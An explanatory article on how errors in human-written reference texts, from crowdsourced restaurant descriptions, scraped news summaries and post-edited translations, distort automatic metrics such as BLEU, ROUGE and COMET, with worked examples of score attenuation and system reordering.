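# Errors in Human-Written Reference Texts and the Validity of Automatic Metrics for Generated Text

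## What reference texts are and how metrics use them

To measure how well a program translates documents, summarises articles or turns database records into sentences, researchers usually run it on a fixed set of inputs and compare each output with a reference text that a person wrote for the same input. The reference text serves as the standard. A metric is the formula or program that turns this comparison into a score.

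Human judges can also read the outputs, and researchers trust their verdict more, but this is slow and expensive. When Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the best-known metric in *BLEU* (2002), they pointed out that a human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers needed to check the effect of changes they made every day. Their metric assumes that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. This works only if both the measure of closeness and the human text are sound. A mistake in the human text lowers the score of an accurate output and raises the score of an output that repeats the mistake.

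### Three tasks

In data-to-text generation, the input is a set of structured facts and the output is a sentence or short paragraph that expresses them. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, asked crowd workers to describe restaurants. Each input is a meaning representation, which consists of three to eight attributes, or slots, with their values. One input has the name Loch Fyne, the type restaurant, French food, a price range of less than £20 and "yes" for family friendly. The dataset has 8.1 references per input on average. One worker described Loch Fyne as "a French family friendly restaurant catering to a budget of below £20". Another wrote of "wine and cheese at a low cost", though wine and cheese are not in the input, and left out that the food is French.

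In summarisation, the input is a document. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 BBC news articles and used the introductory sentence of each as the reference summary of the rest. One article describes how a middle-aged man and a young girl died on Sao Joao beach, south-west of Lisbon, when they could not avoid a plane. Its reference reports the deaths of a man and a child after "a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal". The journalists reworded so heavily that 36% of the words in the references do not occur in the articles they summarise.

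Translation has the longest record of automatic scoring. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, pair the English headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" with the German reference "Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen, da Kirchen in Harlem Probleme haben". They also had linguists rewrite the German as freely as the meaning allowed. One rewritten version begins with the problems of Harlem's churches and ends with the silent bells. This version is just as good a translation as the original reference, but it shares far fewer word sequences with a literal translation.

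### BLEU

BLEU measures closeness by counting shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4 it yields a precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to fool. Papineni and colleagues imagine a system that prints "the" seven times where the reference is "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the output occurs in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count: a word can match only as often as it occurs in the reference, here twice, and the precision drops to 2/7. In full,

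$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C} \min\left(\mathrm{count}_C(g),\ \max_{R}\,\mathrm{count}_R(g)\right)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C}\mathrm{count}_C(g)}$$

where *C* runs over all output sentences in the test set, *g* over the distinct n-grams in a sentence, and *R* over the references for that sentence. The four precisions then enter a geometric mean:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

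Precision falls roughly exponentially as *n* grows, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single-word matches. With the geometric mean, all four lengths meaningfully affect the score. The geometric mean also makes the score zero if any one precision is zero. This is rare over a whole test set but common for a single sentence, so sentence-level versions of BLEU add a smoothing term.

BP is the brevity penalty, *c* the total length of the outputs and *r* the total length of the references. The penalty is needed because an output consisting only of "of the" would have perfect precision. Recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, would also penalize short outputs, but it works poorly with several references, which Papineni and colleagues wanted to use. If three translators wrote "always", "invariably" and "perpetually", an output containing all three adverbs would have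 the highest recall but be the worst sentence.

When there are several references, BLEU limits the credit for each n-gram to its largest count in any single reference. To calculate the reference length *r*, it uses the reference closest in length to each output sentence. More references give the output more chances to match, so the same output scores higher. On a test set of about 500 sentences, a competent human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, both far below the maximum of 1.

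Researchers usually report BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, where gaps of a point or two have often counted as progress. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between commonly used configurations of BLEU, mainly because teams normalised the reference and split it into words differently. To remedy this, Post created SacreBLEU, which processes the reference the same way for every user.

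### Other metrics

ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, mainly measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. chrF compares sequences of characters, so "run" and "running" count as a partial match.

All of these metrics depend on surface form. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give an example where the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Their alternative uses BERT, a neural language model, to turn each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. It matches each output word with the most similar reference word and averages the similarities to get precision. It then matches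 each reference word with the most similar output word to get recall, and BERTScore combines the two.

Learned metrics replace the fixed formula with a model that predicts human ratings. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained a multilingual language model to predict translation quality from the source, the output and the reference. MetricX is similar; its 2025 version was made by training Google's Gemma 3 model on human scores from 2015 to 2023. Such models agree with human ratings better than BLEU does, but they have quirks. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, gave COMET empty English–German translations, for which BLEU would be zero, and got an average score of 0.335, against 0.837 for a real system. They also note that COMET has no defined way of using more than one reference.

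A reference-free metric needs only the input and the output. In translation this is called quality estimation, and the simplest approach is to train a model like COMET without the reference; CometKiwi is the standard example. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys many other approaches. Some metrics test whether the input logically implies the output, or whether both texts give the same answers to a set of questions. Others compare the output with a pseudo-reference from another system, or prompt a large language model to act as judge. Ito and colleagues warn that checking the output against the input is little use for detecting wordiness or clumsy phrasing.

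Data-to-text generation has an especially simple reference-free measure, because the input is already a list of facts. The slot error rate, as Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) define it in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, is

$$\mathrm{SER} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{missing} + \text{wrong-valued slots}}{\text{slots in the input}}$$

Their script uses pattern matching to find the slots in a text, and it works equally well on system outputs and human references.

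### How researchers validate a metric

A metric is valid to the degree that its scores agree with careful human judgements of the same outputs. The main source of these judgements is WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs contests, called shared tasks, in which many systems translate the same test data. From 2017 its raters gave each segment (a sentence or paragraph) a number from 0 to 100, a protocol called direct assessment. Two more detailed protocols have since replaced it, and *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators mark each error and record its category and severity. The score is then calculated from these marks, usually by subtracting 1 for each minor error and 5 for each major one. In ESA (Error Span Annotation),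 annotators mark each error and its severity but not its category, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves on a slider. In the guidance, 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect".

Researchers measure agreement between human and automatic scores at two levels. At system level, they average each system's scores over the test set and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. At segment level, they check whether the metric scores a better translation of a passage higher than a worse one. Agreement is much harder to achieve at segment level, because averaging over the test set partly cancels a metric's errors on single passages.

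Pairwise accuracy, the easiest measure to interpret, is the proportion of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. Kendall's tau carries nearly the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.72 means that 86% of pairs agree, and a tau of 0 means that the metric does no better than chance. A variant, tau-c, adjusts for ties. Pearson's correlation also takes account of the size of the differences, but it is sensitive to a few outlying systems. Since 2024 the WMT metrics task has used soft pairwise accuracy at system level, which gives a metric more credit when the statistical certainty of a difference between two systems is about the same under the metric's scores as under the human scores.

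These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the level at which they were computed and the data behind them. Zouhar and colleagues scored one set of English–German translations with one version of COMET and found a system-level pairwise accuracy of 0.885 and a segment-level tau-c of 0.274. The range of systems also matters. Freitag and colleagues report a tau of 0.72 between BLEU and human ratings for the 22 English–German systems of WMT 2019. They add that this figure makes the metric look better than it is, because any measure that can separate the best systems from the worst ranks most pairs correctly, including the easy ones. The pairs that are hard to rank are among the top few systems, where developers most need an accurate ranking.

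What the raters had to judge also matters, because a metric may agree well with general impressions of quality but poorly with checks of the facts. Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five sets of translations from Chinese, three by machines and two by people, and BLEU ranked them in the same order as judges who read only the English. Judges who could read the Chinese could not rank one human translator above the other. For summaries, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, told annotators to mark only the words that the article did not support and to ignore other aspects of quality.

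### Four ways a reference can mislead

A reference may contain factual errors, be badly worded, follow the source language too closely, or be faultless and still differ from an equally good output. Any of these can lower a good output's score. Each needs a different fix, but a low score alone does not show which one caused it.

Semantic noise is a mismatch between a reference and its input, where the writer has left out, added or changed facts. Dušek and colleagues show an input for a coffee shop named Cotto with seven slots, including a riverside location and a price below £20. One of its references puts Cotto in the city centre and omits the price. With one wrong value and one missing slot, its SER is 2/7, or about 29%. Writers can also invent details. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reproduces a reference from the E2E dataset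 that advertises "Tuscan Beef" at £10.50, though the input specifies only English food and a cheap price range.

Information added to a reference can also be true. In one BBC example from Maynez and colleagues, the reference summary dates a London mayoral election to 2016, which the article never mentions. Journalists know things that their articles leave out, and Maynez and colleagues argue that such additions are acceptable in a summary if they are factually correct. They concede that the field has not agreed on this. The dispute matters little for scoring, because a system that keeps strictly to the article will fail to match "2016" either way.

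A reference can have every fact right and still read badly, so someone who checks only for factual errors would miss the problem. A third reference for Loch Fyne calls it a restaurant "with a family setting and perfect on the wallet". In the BLEU experiment, one of the two human translators was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English, and the judges who read only the English marked that translator down. Papineni and colleagues suspected that the bilingual judges paid more attention to meaning than to fluency.

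Translationese is subtler, because a translationese reference may be accurate and grammatical. Graham and Haddow (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, use the term for the unusual features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. Translators tend to keep the source's word order and choose words close to its vocabulary. The German reference for the Harlem headline, for example, keeps the English order, with bells first and churches second. Machine translation systems often do the same, so literal outputs match the reference more than freer, more natural ones do. Translationese in the reference can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) summarises earlier findings that BLEU is higher against such references and that most of the matches are common,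 unspecific n-grams.

Even a correct reference can penalize a good translation. Papineni and colleagues knew that a sentence usually has many perfect translations, and that a system that wrote "East Asian economy" would lose points if every reference happened to say "economy of East Asia". They expected such penalties to cancel out, because they fall on all systems alike and because translators with different styles would write the references. This argument is reasonable for differences in wording, at least over a large test set. It fails when the references share a habit that only some systems have, which is what Freitag and colleagues criticize about translationese. The same reasoning applies to semantic noise. If crowd workers regularly drop a certain slot, a system that also drops it has an advantage that averaging will not remove.

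## How reference texts are collected, what they cost and where errors enter

The source of reference errors largely determines whether they cancel out over a test set or push scores in one direction. Dataset builders mainly pay crowd workers to write references, scrape text published for another purpose, pair existing tables with existing text, or hire professional translators. The first three methods are cheap, and usually nobody checks the references against the input. Translation costs much more and carries a distinct risk that the translator secretly started from machine output.

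### Crowdsourcing

The E2E restaurant dataset is well documented because its makers published a pilot study before collecting it and a long report afterwards. The pilot, *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (Novikova, Lemon and Rieser, 2016), used CrowdFlower, a website where people did small tasks for pay. Workers earned $0.02 per restaurant description, the site's standard rate. The researchers expected each description to take about 20 seconds, which would come to $3.60 an hour. But a task took about 350 seconds on average and produced three or so descriptions, which works out to nearly two minutes per description and about 70 cents an hour.

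The researchers kept this setup for the full dataset. At two cents each, its 51,426 descriptions would have cost about $1,030 before platform fees. They chose not to pay more because earlier studies had found that higher pay tended not to improve the work and could tempt unqualified workers to cheat. This is a reasonable argument against higher pay, but it doesn't show that 20 seconds is enough to express up to eight facts accurately.

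Quality control was mostly automatic. The platform removed workers who finished a page in under 20 seconds. Workers needed an internet address in Canada, the United Kingdom or the United States, and the instructions asked for native speakers of English. A script then rejected any text that contained unusual characters, repeated an earlier submission or was too short. The minimum length in characters was

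$$\text{minimum length} = \text{characters in the input} - 10 \times \text{number of attributes}$$

The 10 stands for the average length of an attribute's name plus its brackets, so the formula gives roughly the combined length of the values. The input "name[Loch Fyne], eatType[restaurant], familyFriendly[yes], priceRange[cheap], food[Japanese]" has 92 characters and five attributes, so the minimum is 42. The sentence "Loch Fyne is a restaurant with Japanese food." has 45 characters and passes, though it leaves out the price and the fact that families are welcome.

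In trials the scripts caught every bad submission, but they tested for malformed text. The pilot also had a check for required elements, such as the restaurant's name, but Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) no longer list it in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*. None of the checks they list compares the facts in a description with those in the input, so the invented Tuscan Beef at £10.50 could get through as easily as an omission.

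The pilot study gives three possible reasons for poor crowdsourced data: the task is too complex or badly explained, the pay is too low for people to work conscientiously, or the task is open-ended, with no correct answer to check against. Researchers can fix the first two at added cost. The third is hard to avoid when collecting references, because the worker's text is supposed to become the correct answer.

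The instructions also left room for omissions, although the two published accounts differ. In the paper that introduced the dataset, Novikova and colleagues write that workers had to express all the useful information but could skip a value they considered unimportant. In the 2019 report, Dušek and colleagues write that workers had to express everything but faced no penalty for skipping a value. A description without the price is an error on the second account, but on the first it is a legitimate choice that a good system should learn when to make.

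Some omissions came from the way workers saw the input. People who read "cheap" tend to write "cheap", so the researchers also tried replacing the list of attributes with icons on a city map. For one restaurant, the list produced "Loch Fyne is a family friendly restaurant serving cheap Japanese food", while the picture produced a sentence about "low cost Japanese style cuisine". Raters found the picture-based descriptions more natural, more informative and better phrased, by about half a point on a six-point scale. But it is hard to draw an icon that means "restaurant" rather than "pub", and workers who saw pictures tended to leave out the type of venue. According to the 2019 report, the team therefore used pictures for only 20% of the dataset, although the 2017 paper mentions only pictures. Workers also made the opposite error, writing "restaurant" when the input gave no type of venue.

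The researchers collected several references per input to help systems cope with this noise, but this does little when the prompt leads many workers to omit the same slot. Repairing the texts afterwards is harder. Dušek and colleagues point out in their study of semantic noise that a script can change an input to fit a faulty description but cannot rewrite the description to fit the input.

### Crowd workers who use language models

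Crowd workers can now have a chatbot write their texts. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarisation task, which is the estimate closest to reference writing. Xu and Malkin (2026), who cite this figure in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasting in a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using a model. The flagged share was 8% on Prolific, a platform geared to academic research, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the study could not confirm who had used a model, but neither weakness is likely to explain a tenfold gap.

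These rates come from survey answers and may differ for a restaurant description written for two cents. But the kind of screening used for E2E would have done little here, since every participant was in the United States and had an approval rate above 98%. The flagged participants also took longer, with a median time of 607 seconds against 372 for the others, though this difference was not statistically significant.

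Stronger measures had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% of responses were now of very low quality, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies. On Prolific, nobody who was simply asked not to use AI appeared to have used it. But in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Prolific participants were explicitly told not to use outside models, and the researchers judged that some had very likely pasted text from one.

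Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had crowdsourced free text, 44 had seen responses they believed a language model had written. More than half of these 44 excluded such responses, but about one in seven kept them without any special treatment, so some machine text is probably entering datasets as human writing.

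References written with a model are not necessarily less accurate, and a good model may well omit fewer slots than a hurried worker. The greater worry is that they are no longer independent of the systems they are used to judge. Xu and Malkin found that suspected model answers were more similar in meaning to one another (0.535 on average) than the other answers were (0.347). Such references would probably favour systems that write in the same style, especially those built on the same model.

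### Scraping

Summaries take much more work to write than restaurant descriptions. The test set of CNN/DailyMail, one of the standard summarisation datasets, has about 11,000 news articles averaging 682 words. One person reading 230 words a minute would need around 540 hours just to read them, and the training set is 26 times larger.

Scraping avoids this work by using text that is already on the web page. XSum uses the introductory sentences of BBC articles. CNN/DailyMail, which began as a question-answering dataset, uses the highlights, the short bullet points that the two news sites print with a story. Gigaword, an older dataset with 3.8 million training examples, uses the headline as the reference and the article's first sentence as the input. Journalists and editors wrote all of these for people reading the news, not as summaries of the exact text that the system receives.

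The main source of error in XSum is that it removes each article's opening sentence to use as the reference. That sentence often says who did what, where and when, and the rest of the article need not repeat all of this. Any fact the journalist stated only there is missing from the input, so a system can produce it only by guessing or from general knowledge. The highlights used as references in CNN/DailyMail cause fewer errors, presumably because the article stays whole and the highlights restate parts of it. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, found CNN/DailyMail the cleanest of the three datasets.

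Gigaword's references are headlines that cover a whole article, but each input is a single sentence. Some references also contain text left over from the newsroom. One headline ends with the reporter's byline, "by Carole Landry". Another example pairs a sentence about the United States beating Uruguay 21–16 to reach the Rugby World Cup with the reference "London testing, please ignore." A perfect summary of the match would share no words with that reference.

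A person would spot that one at once, but many cases are less clear. Tejaswin and colleagues sorted 600 examples by hand into six categories, three for kinds of noise and three for the difficulty of the summary. Two of them labelled each example independently and agreed on only about 70% before discussing the rest. Checking a scraped dataset therefore takes more than a quick look at each pair, which helps explain why its builders rarely do it.

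### Pairing tables with existing text

Data-to-text researchers can also use existing text if they have a table to go with it. WikiBio, a dataset of more than 700,000 Wikipedia biographies, uses each article's infobox (the panel of facts beside the article) as the input and the article's first sentence as the reference.

Crowd workers at least see the input they write about. WikiBio pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia article with a sentence from the same article, and neither was written from the other. Wikipedia's editors may have written them years apart and had no reason to make them cover the same facts. Suppose a footballer's infobox lists her date of birth, her clubs and the number of goals she scored, while the article begins by calling her a retired Scottish midfielder who later coached the national team. Even if every statement is true, the reference adds facts that are not in the infobox,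 such as her coaching, and omits others, such as her clubs.

These mismatches also follow a pattern, because first sentences of biographies tend to give nationality and occupation whether or not the infobox does. A system that guesses these details will therefore often match the reference. The text is free, but removing the mismatches would mean reading hundreds of thousands of pairs or relying on a program to find them.

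### Professional translation

WMT has translation agencies make its references. It told them to translate from scratch, without machine translation, but moved away from this rule in 2026. The agencies' work varies in quality and cost. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, compare four Czech translations of part of the WMT 2020 English news test. Two came from standard vendors, one from a high-quality vendor and one from academics who study translation. The paper's budget calculations use assumed costs rather than quoted prices, with the high-quality vendor costing twice as much as a standard vendor and the academics three times as much.

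WMT does not allow agencies to produce references by post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Post-editing is cheaper, so an agency can save money by breaking this rule, and Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) report that most translation companies had already adopted neural machine translation. WMT's 2020 instructions warned that the organisers could detect post-editing and would reject it, but that year they missed it in the official English–Czech reference, which came from one of the two standard vendors.

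Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021) describe how they found out in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*. They noticed that Online-B, WMT's label for an anonymous online translation service, had the highest BLEU score of all the systems, although human raters put it well below the best one, CUNI-DocTransformer. They then compared the scores with those from two new references by professional translators whom they had hired themselves:

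| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, official reference | BLEU, first new reference | BLEU, second new reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 82.8 | 35.88 | 36.50 | 30.17 |
| Online-B | 70.5 | 41.11 | 31.08 | 26.39 |

Online-B leads by five points when scored against the official reference but trails when scored against either of the new ones. In 104 of the 130 documents, the official reference was closer to Online-B's output than to the better system's. When Kloudová and colleagues raised this with the agency, it admitted that it had post-edited machine translation.

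Post-editing left errors in the reference. Online-B had misspelled the company name Endeavor as "Endeavour", and the post-editor kept the mistake. It had also mistranslated an invitation to a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at someone's mansion, and the post-editor made this worse by turning Taco Tuesday into a restaurant near the mansion. In another sentence, a quantity of gas "at the start of 2019" became the current quantity. Overall, the post-editor improved fluency by 2.70 points on a ten-point scale and accuracy by 2.23. This fits how people tend to post-edit, since they can spot an awkward phrase by reading only the Czech but catch a smooth mistranslation only when they go back to the English.

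Even so, human raters scored the official reference above every machine translation, so it would have passed an ordinary quality check. Its main flaw was that it resembled one competing system's output, which rating the reference on its own would not reveal.

Three years later, in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023) similarly suspected that one of the two Hebrew–English references was a post-edited output of that year's Online-B, which may or may not be the same service as the earlier Online-B. They report no admission from the agency this time. The reference was again very good, with fewer and milder errors than any system.

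Professional references can also be bad. In the same contest, annotators marked errors in the Chinese–English reference as if it were another system's output. It scored worse than 11 of the 15 machine translations, with an average of 4.83 penalty points per segment against 2.10 for the best system. Freitag and colleagues checked the annotations again and confirmed that the reference contained many errors. They found this out only because they had paid professional translators to mark errors in the reference, which they did for just three language pairs.

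### Why most inputs have only one reference

E2E has about eight references per input, while older restaurant datasets have two or fewer. Scraped datasets normally have one, because an article has only one opening sentence. A second reference would require paying a writer, the expense that scraping is meant to avoid.

In translation, the obstacle to using multiple references is price. Each additional reference costs about as much as the first, and a set from all four of Zouhar and Bojar's sources would cost seven times as much as one from the cheapest. Teams can instead spend the money on more test sentences. Multiple references also require a workaround with metrics such as COMET, so Zouhar and Bojar score each output against one reference at a time and average the results. They note that researchers have rarely used multiple references even with BLEU.

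A single reference is also harder to check. At WMT 2020, the official Czech reference looked fine to human raters. Kloudová and colleagues commissioned two new translations of all 1,418 segments so they could compare the official one with independent texts.

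## What one faulty reference does to a BLEU score

In the Cotto example, suppose the input says that the coffee shop is cheap and on the riverside. One system correctly writes "Cotto is a cheap coffee shop by the river". Another leaves out the price and writes "Cotto is a coffee shop by the river". BLEU should score the correct output higher, but whether it does depends on the reference.

If the reference is complete and happens to match the right output word for word, the right output scores 1.00. All eight words of the faulty output also occur in this reference, so its single-word precision is perfect. The omission lowers precision only for longer n-grams, because dropping "cheap" puts "a" next to "coffee", and no n-gram that spans this join occurs in the reference. The faulty output is also one word shorter than the reference, so it receives a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 9/8) = 0.88.

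Now suppose the reference writer also forgot the price. The faulty output scores 1.00, and the correct output gets no credit for any n-gram that contains "cheap". The correct output has no brevity penalty, because it is longer than the reference.

| | Faulty output, complete reference | Right output, reference without "cheap" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 8 of 8 | 8 of 9 |
| Matching 2-grams | 6 of 7 | 6 of 8 |
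| Matching 3-grams | 4 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Matching 4-grams | 2 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.88 | 1 |
| Sentence BLEU, unsmoothed | 0.61 | 0.60 |

BLEU falls by about 0.4 when the output and the reference differ by this one word, whether the error is in the output or the reference. If both references are available, both outputs score 1.00 because each matches one of them exactly.

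Differences in wording can lower a BLEU score more than the omission does. "Cotto is a cheap riverside coffee shop" is accurate but scores only 0.37 against the complete reference, well below the output that left out the price. In a real test set, the effect of semantic noise is added to many such penalties.

### From one sentence to a test set

Suppose that a share *p* of the references omits the price, at random, and that one system always states the price while another never does. Averaged over many sentences like this one, the scores are

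$$\text{right} \approx 1 - 0.40\,p, \qquad \text{faulty} \approx 0.61 + 0.39\,p$$

| Share of references without the price | Right system | Faulty system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 | −0.09 |

The lines cross near *p* = 0.49. Pooling the n-gram counts over the whole test set, as researchers normally do, moves the crossing only to about 0.51. Below the crossing, the right system still scores higher, but by a smaller margin than it should.

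If system A omits the price in a share *a* of its outputs and system B in a share *b*, A's lead is (*b* − *a*)(0.39 − 0.79*p*), where *p* is the share of references that omit the price. The second factor is the same for every pair of systems, so random omissions in the references shrink all the gaps by the same proportion and leave the order unchanged, as long as fewer than about half the references have the fault.

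The same thing happens with any metric that makes errors at a fixed rate. Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, analyse metrics that label each output adequate or inadequate. If a metric accepts a share ρ of the adequate outputs and rejects a share η of the inadequate ones, a system whose outputs are adequate with probability α gets the label "adequate" with probability

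$$\alpha\rho + (1-\alpha)(1-\eta)$$

Subtracting this expression for two systems gives their true difference multiplied by (ρ + η − 1). A metric that is right 70% of the time in both cases thus reduces a true difference of ten percentage points to four. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests whether language models can work out how a program's running time grows, reports a similar result. It corrupted test labels on purpose and compared 12 models, and each model's score changed by nearly the same factor.

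Whether *p* stays below one half in practice depends on the fault. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that between 18.6% and 86.7% of the reference segments in translation test sets contain at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. But these figures include minor style errors, and the crossing at 0.49 applies to one particular fault that also appears in some system's output.

### Independent noise weakens correlations

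A shrinking gap also lowers the correlation between metric scores and human ratings. Statisticians have known the standard formula for this, called attenuation, since 1904. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, set it out for measurements in biology. Applied here, one variable is the score that a metric would give with a perfect reference and the other is the true quality of the output. Researchers observe both with some random error added. The observed correlation is then

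$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{error},x}}{\sigma^2_x}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{error},y}}{\sigma^2_y}\right)}}$$

where each σ² in a denominator is the variance of the error-free quantity. The errors cancel out of the covariance, because they are unrelated to the true values and to each other. They don't cancel out of the variances, which only get larger. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the error variance on each side is three quarters of the true variance, researchers will observe 0.8/1.75, or about 0.46.

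In principle, one can reverse the formula to get the true correlation from the observed one. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, where a score's reliability is the share of its variance that is not error. But the reliabilities are estimates too, and Moss finds that the usual confidence interval, which treats them as exact, can be much too narrow.

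The formula assumes that the error is unrelated to the true value, and a missing fact in a reference breaks this assumption. In the Cotto example, the faulty reference lowers the correct output's score by 0.40 and raises the faulty output's score by 0.39, so the error is negatively correlated with quality, which also reduces the covariance. If half of all outputs and a fifth of the references omit the price, the correlation between BLEU and correctness drops from 1 to about 0.6.

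A bigger test set makes each system's average more exact, so a small gap between systems becomes easier to detect. It doesn't raise a weakened segment-level correlation, but only estimates the weakened value more precisely. The number of sentences needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap. If the scatter of the sentence scores stays the same, a test set in which 20% of the references omit the price needs about 2.8 times as many sentences as a clean one, and with 40% it needs about 29 times as many.

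Von Däniken and colleagues calculate comparable figures for metrics that label each output adequate or inadequate. If the metric is right 70% of the time, 1,000 scored outputs can reliably separate two systems that differ by about ten percentage points, and 10,000 can separate systems that differ by 3.5 points. BLEU did far worse on the English–German translations of WMT 2021. They counted a translation as adequate only if the expert annotators had found no mistake in it, and used a cut-off to turn BLEU scores into yes-or-no labels. The labels were right about 52% of the time, which would make the measured difference between two systems a twenty-fifth of the true one. These calculations assume that human ratings are perfect and that the metric's error rates are the same for every system, but their preliminary experiments contradicted the second assumption.

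### Systematic noise can reorder systems

A metric can rank two systems in the wrong order when its errors favour one of them. Suppose that a fifth of the references omit the price. A system that always states the price scores 0.92. A second system, which omits the price for a random fifth of the inputs, scores 0.87. A third system omits it for exactly the inputs whose references omit it, and scores 1.00. The third system makes as many mistakes as the second, yet it beats the first however small the share of faulty references is.

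A system can gain an unfair lead with much less than perfect imitation. If it drops the price twice as often when the reference does as when the reference includes it, the system overtakes the careful one once a third of the references omit the price. If it drops the price four times as often, a fifth is enough.

A system can learn to make the same kinds of omissions as the test references by training on references from the same source. In the E2E restaurant data, Dušek and colleagues measured a slot error rate of 17.69% in the training references and 11.49% in the test references. Crowd workers wrote both sets under the same instructions, so a system can learn their habits of omission from the first and score higher on the second by repeating them. Consistent with this, when they corrected the training data, one generator's slot errors nearly disappeared while its BLEU against the original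 test references fell slightly.

Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose a way to measure such favouritism. People compare pairs of outputs from two systems, choosing the better one or calling a tie, and the researchers count the cases in which the metric disagrees. In one of their examples, people judge 300 pairs, preferring the first system in 100, preferring the second in 100 and calling 100 ties. If the metric wrongly turns ten wins for the second system into wins for the first, the first appears to lead by 20. If it makes 20 such errors, ten in each direction, the systems remain level. The Favi-Score is the change in the margin divided by the number of errors, which is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. So a metric that makes twice as many errors can still rank the systems more accurately.

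Their real example comes from WMT 2022, where people ranked a second human translation joint first with the system Online-W. The 2022 version of COMET, using the other human translation as its reference, ranked the second one much lower and favoured one of the machine systems. COMET has biases of its own, so this doesn't show that the reference was at fault.

### Bias and variance at system level

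The best-known theoretical treatment of the difference between these two kinds of error is *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021). It describes human ratings and metrics as two ways of estimating which of two systems is better. An average of human ratings is unbiased but varies a lot from sample to sample, while a metric average varies little but may be biased. The paper splits a metric's error rate on pairs of systems into bias, variance and noise in the human ratings. Bias is the share of pairs the metric would still order wrongly with an unlimited test set. By this definition, omissions in the Cotto references cause no bias until *p* passes the crossing, because the metric orders the systems correctly up to that point.

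Wei and Jia estimated these parts by resampling WMT data from 2016 to 2019, which gave 1,324 pairs of systems translating into English. BLEU disagreed with the human ratings on 14.1% of the pairs. Bias accounted for 12.7 percentage points and variance for only 0.7. For summaries, ROUGE was wrong on 29.6% of 136 pairs, and nearly all of that was bias. A larger test set would therefore have fixed very few of the wrong rankings.

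Automatic metrics also have the advantage of low variance. On the translation data, BERTScore was as accurate as 600 human judgements per system. Detecting a difference of one point on the 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgements per comparison, even from an annotator who scored each sentence with perfect consistency. A slightly biased metric may therefore be better than human judgements for comparing two similar systems.

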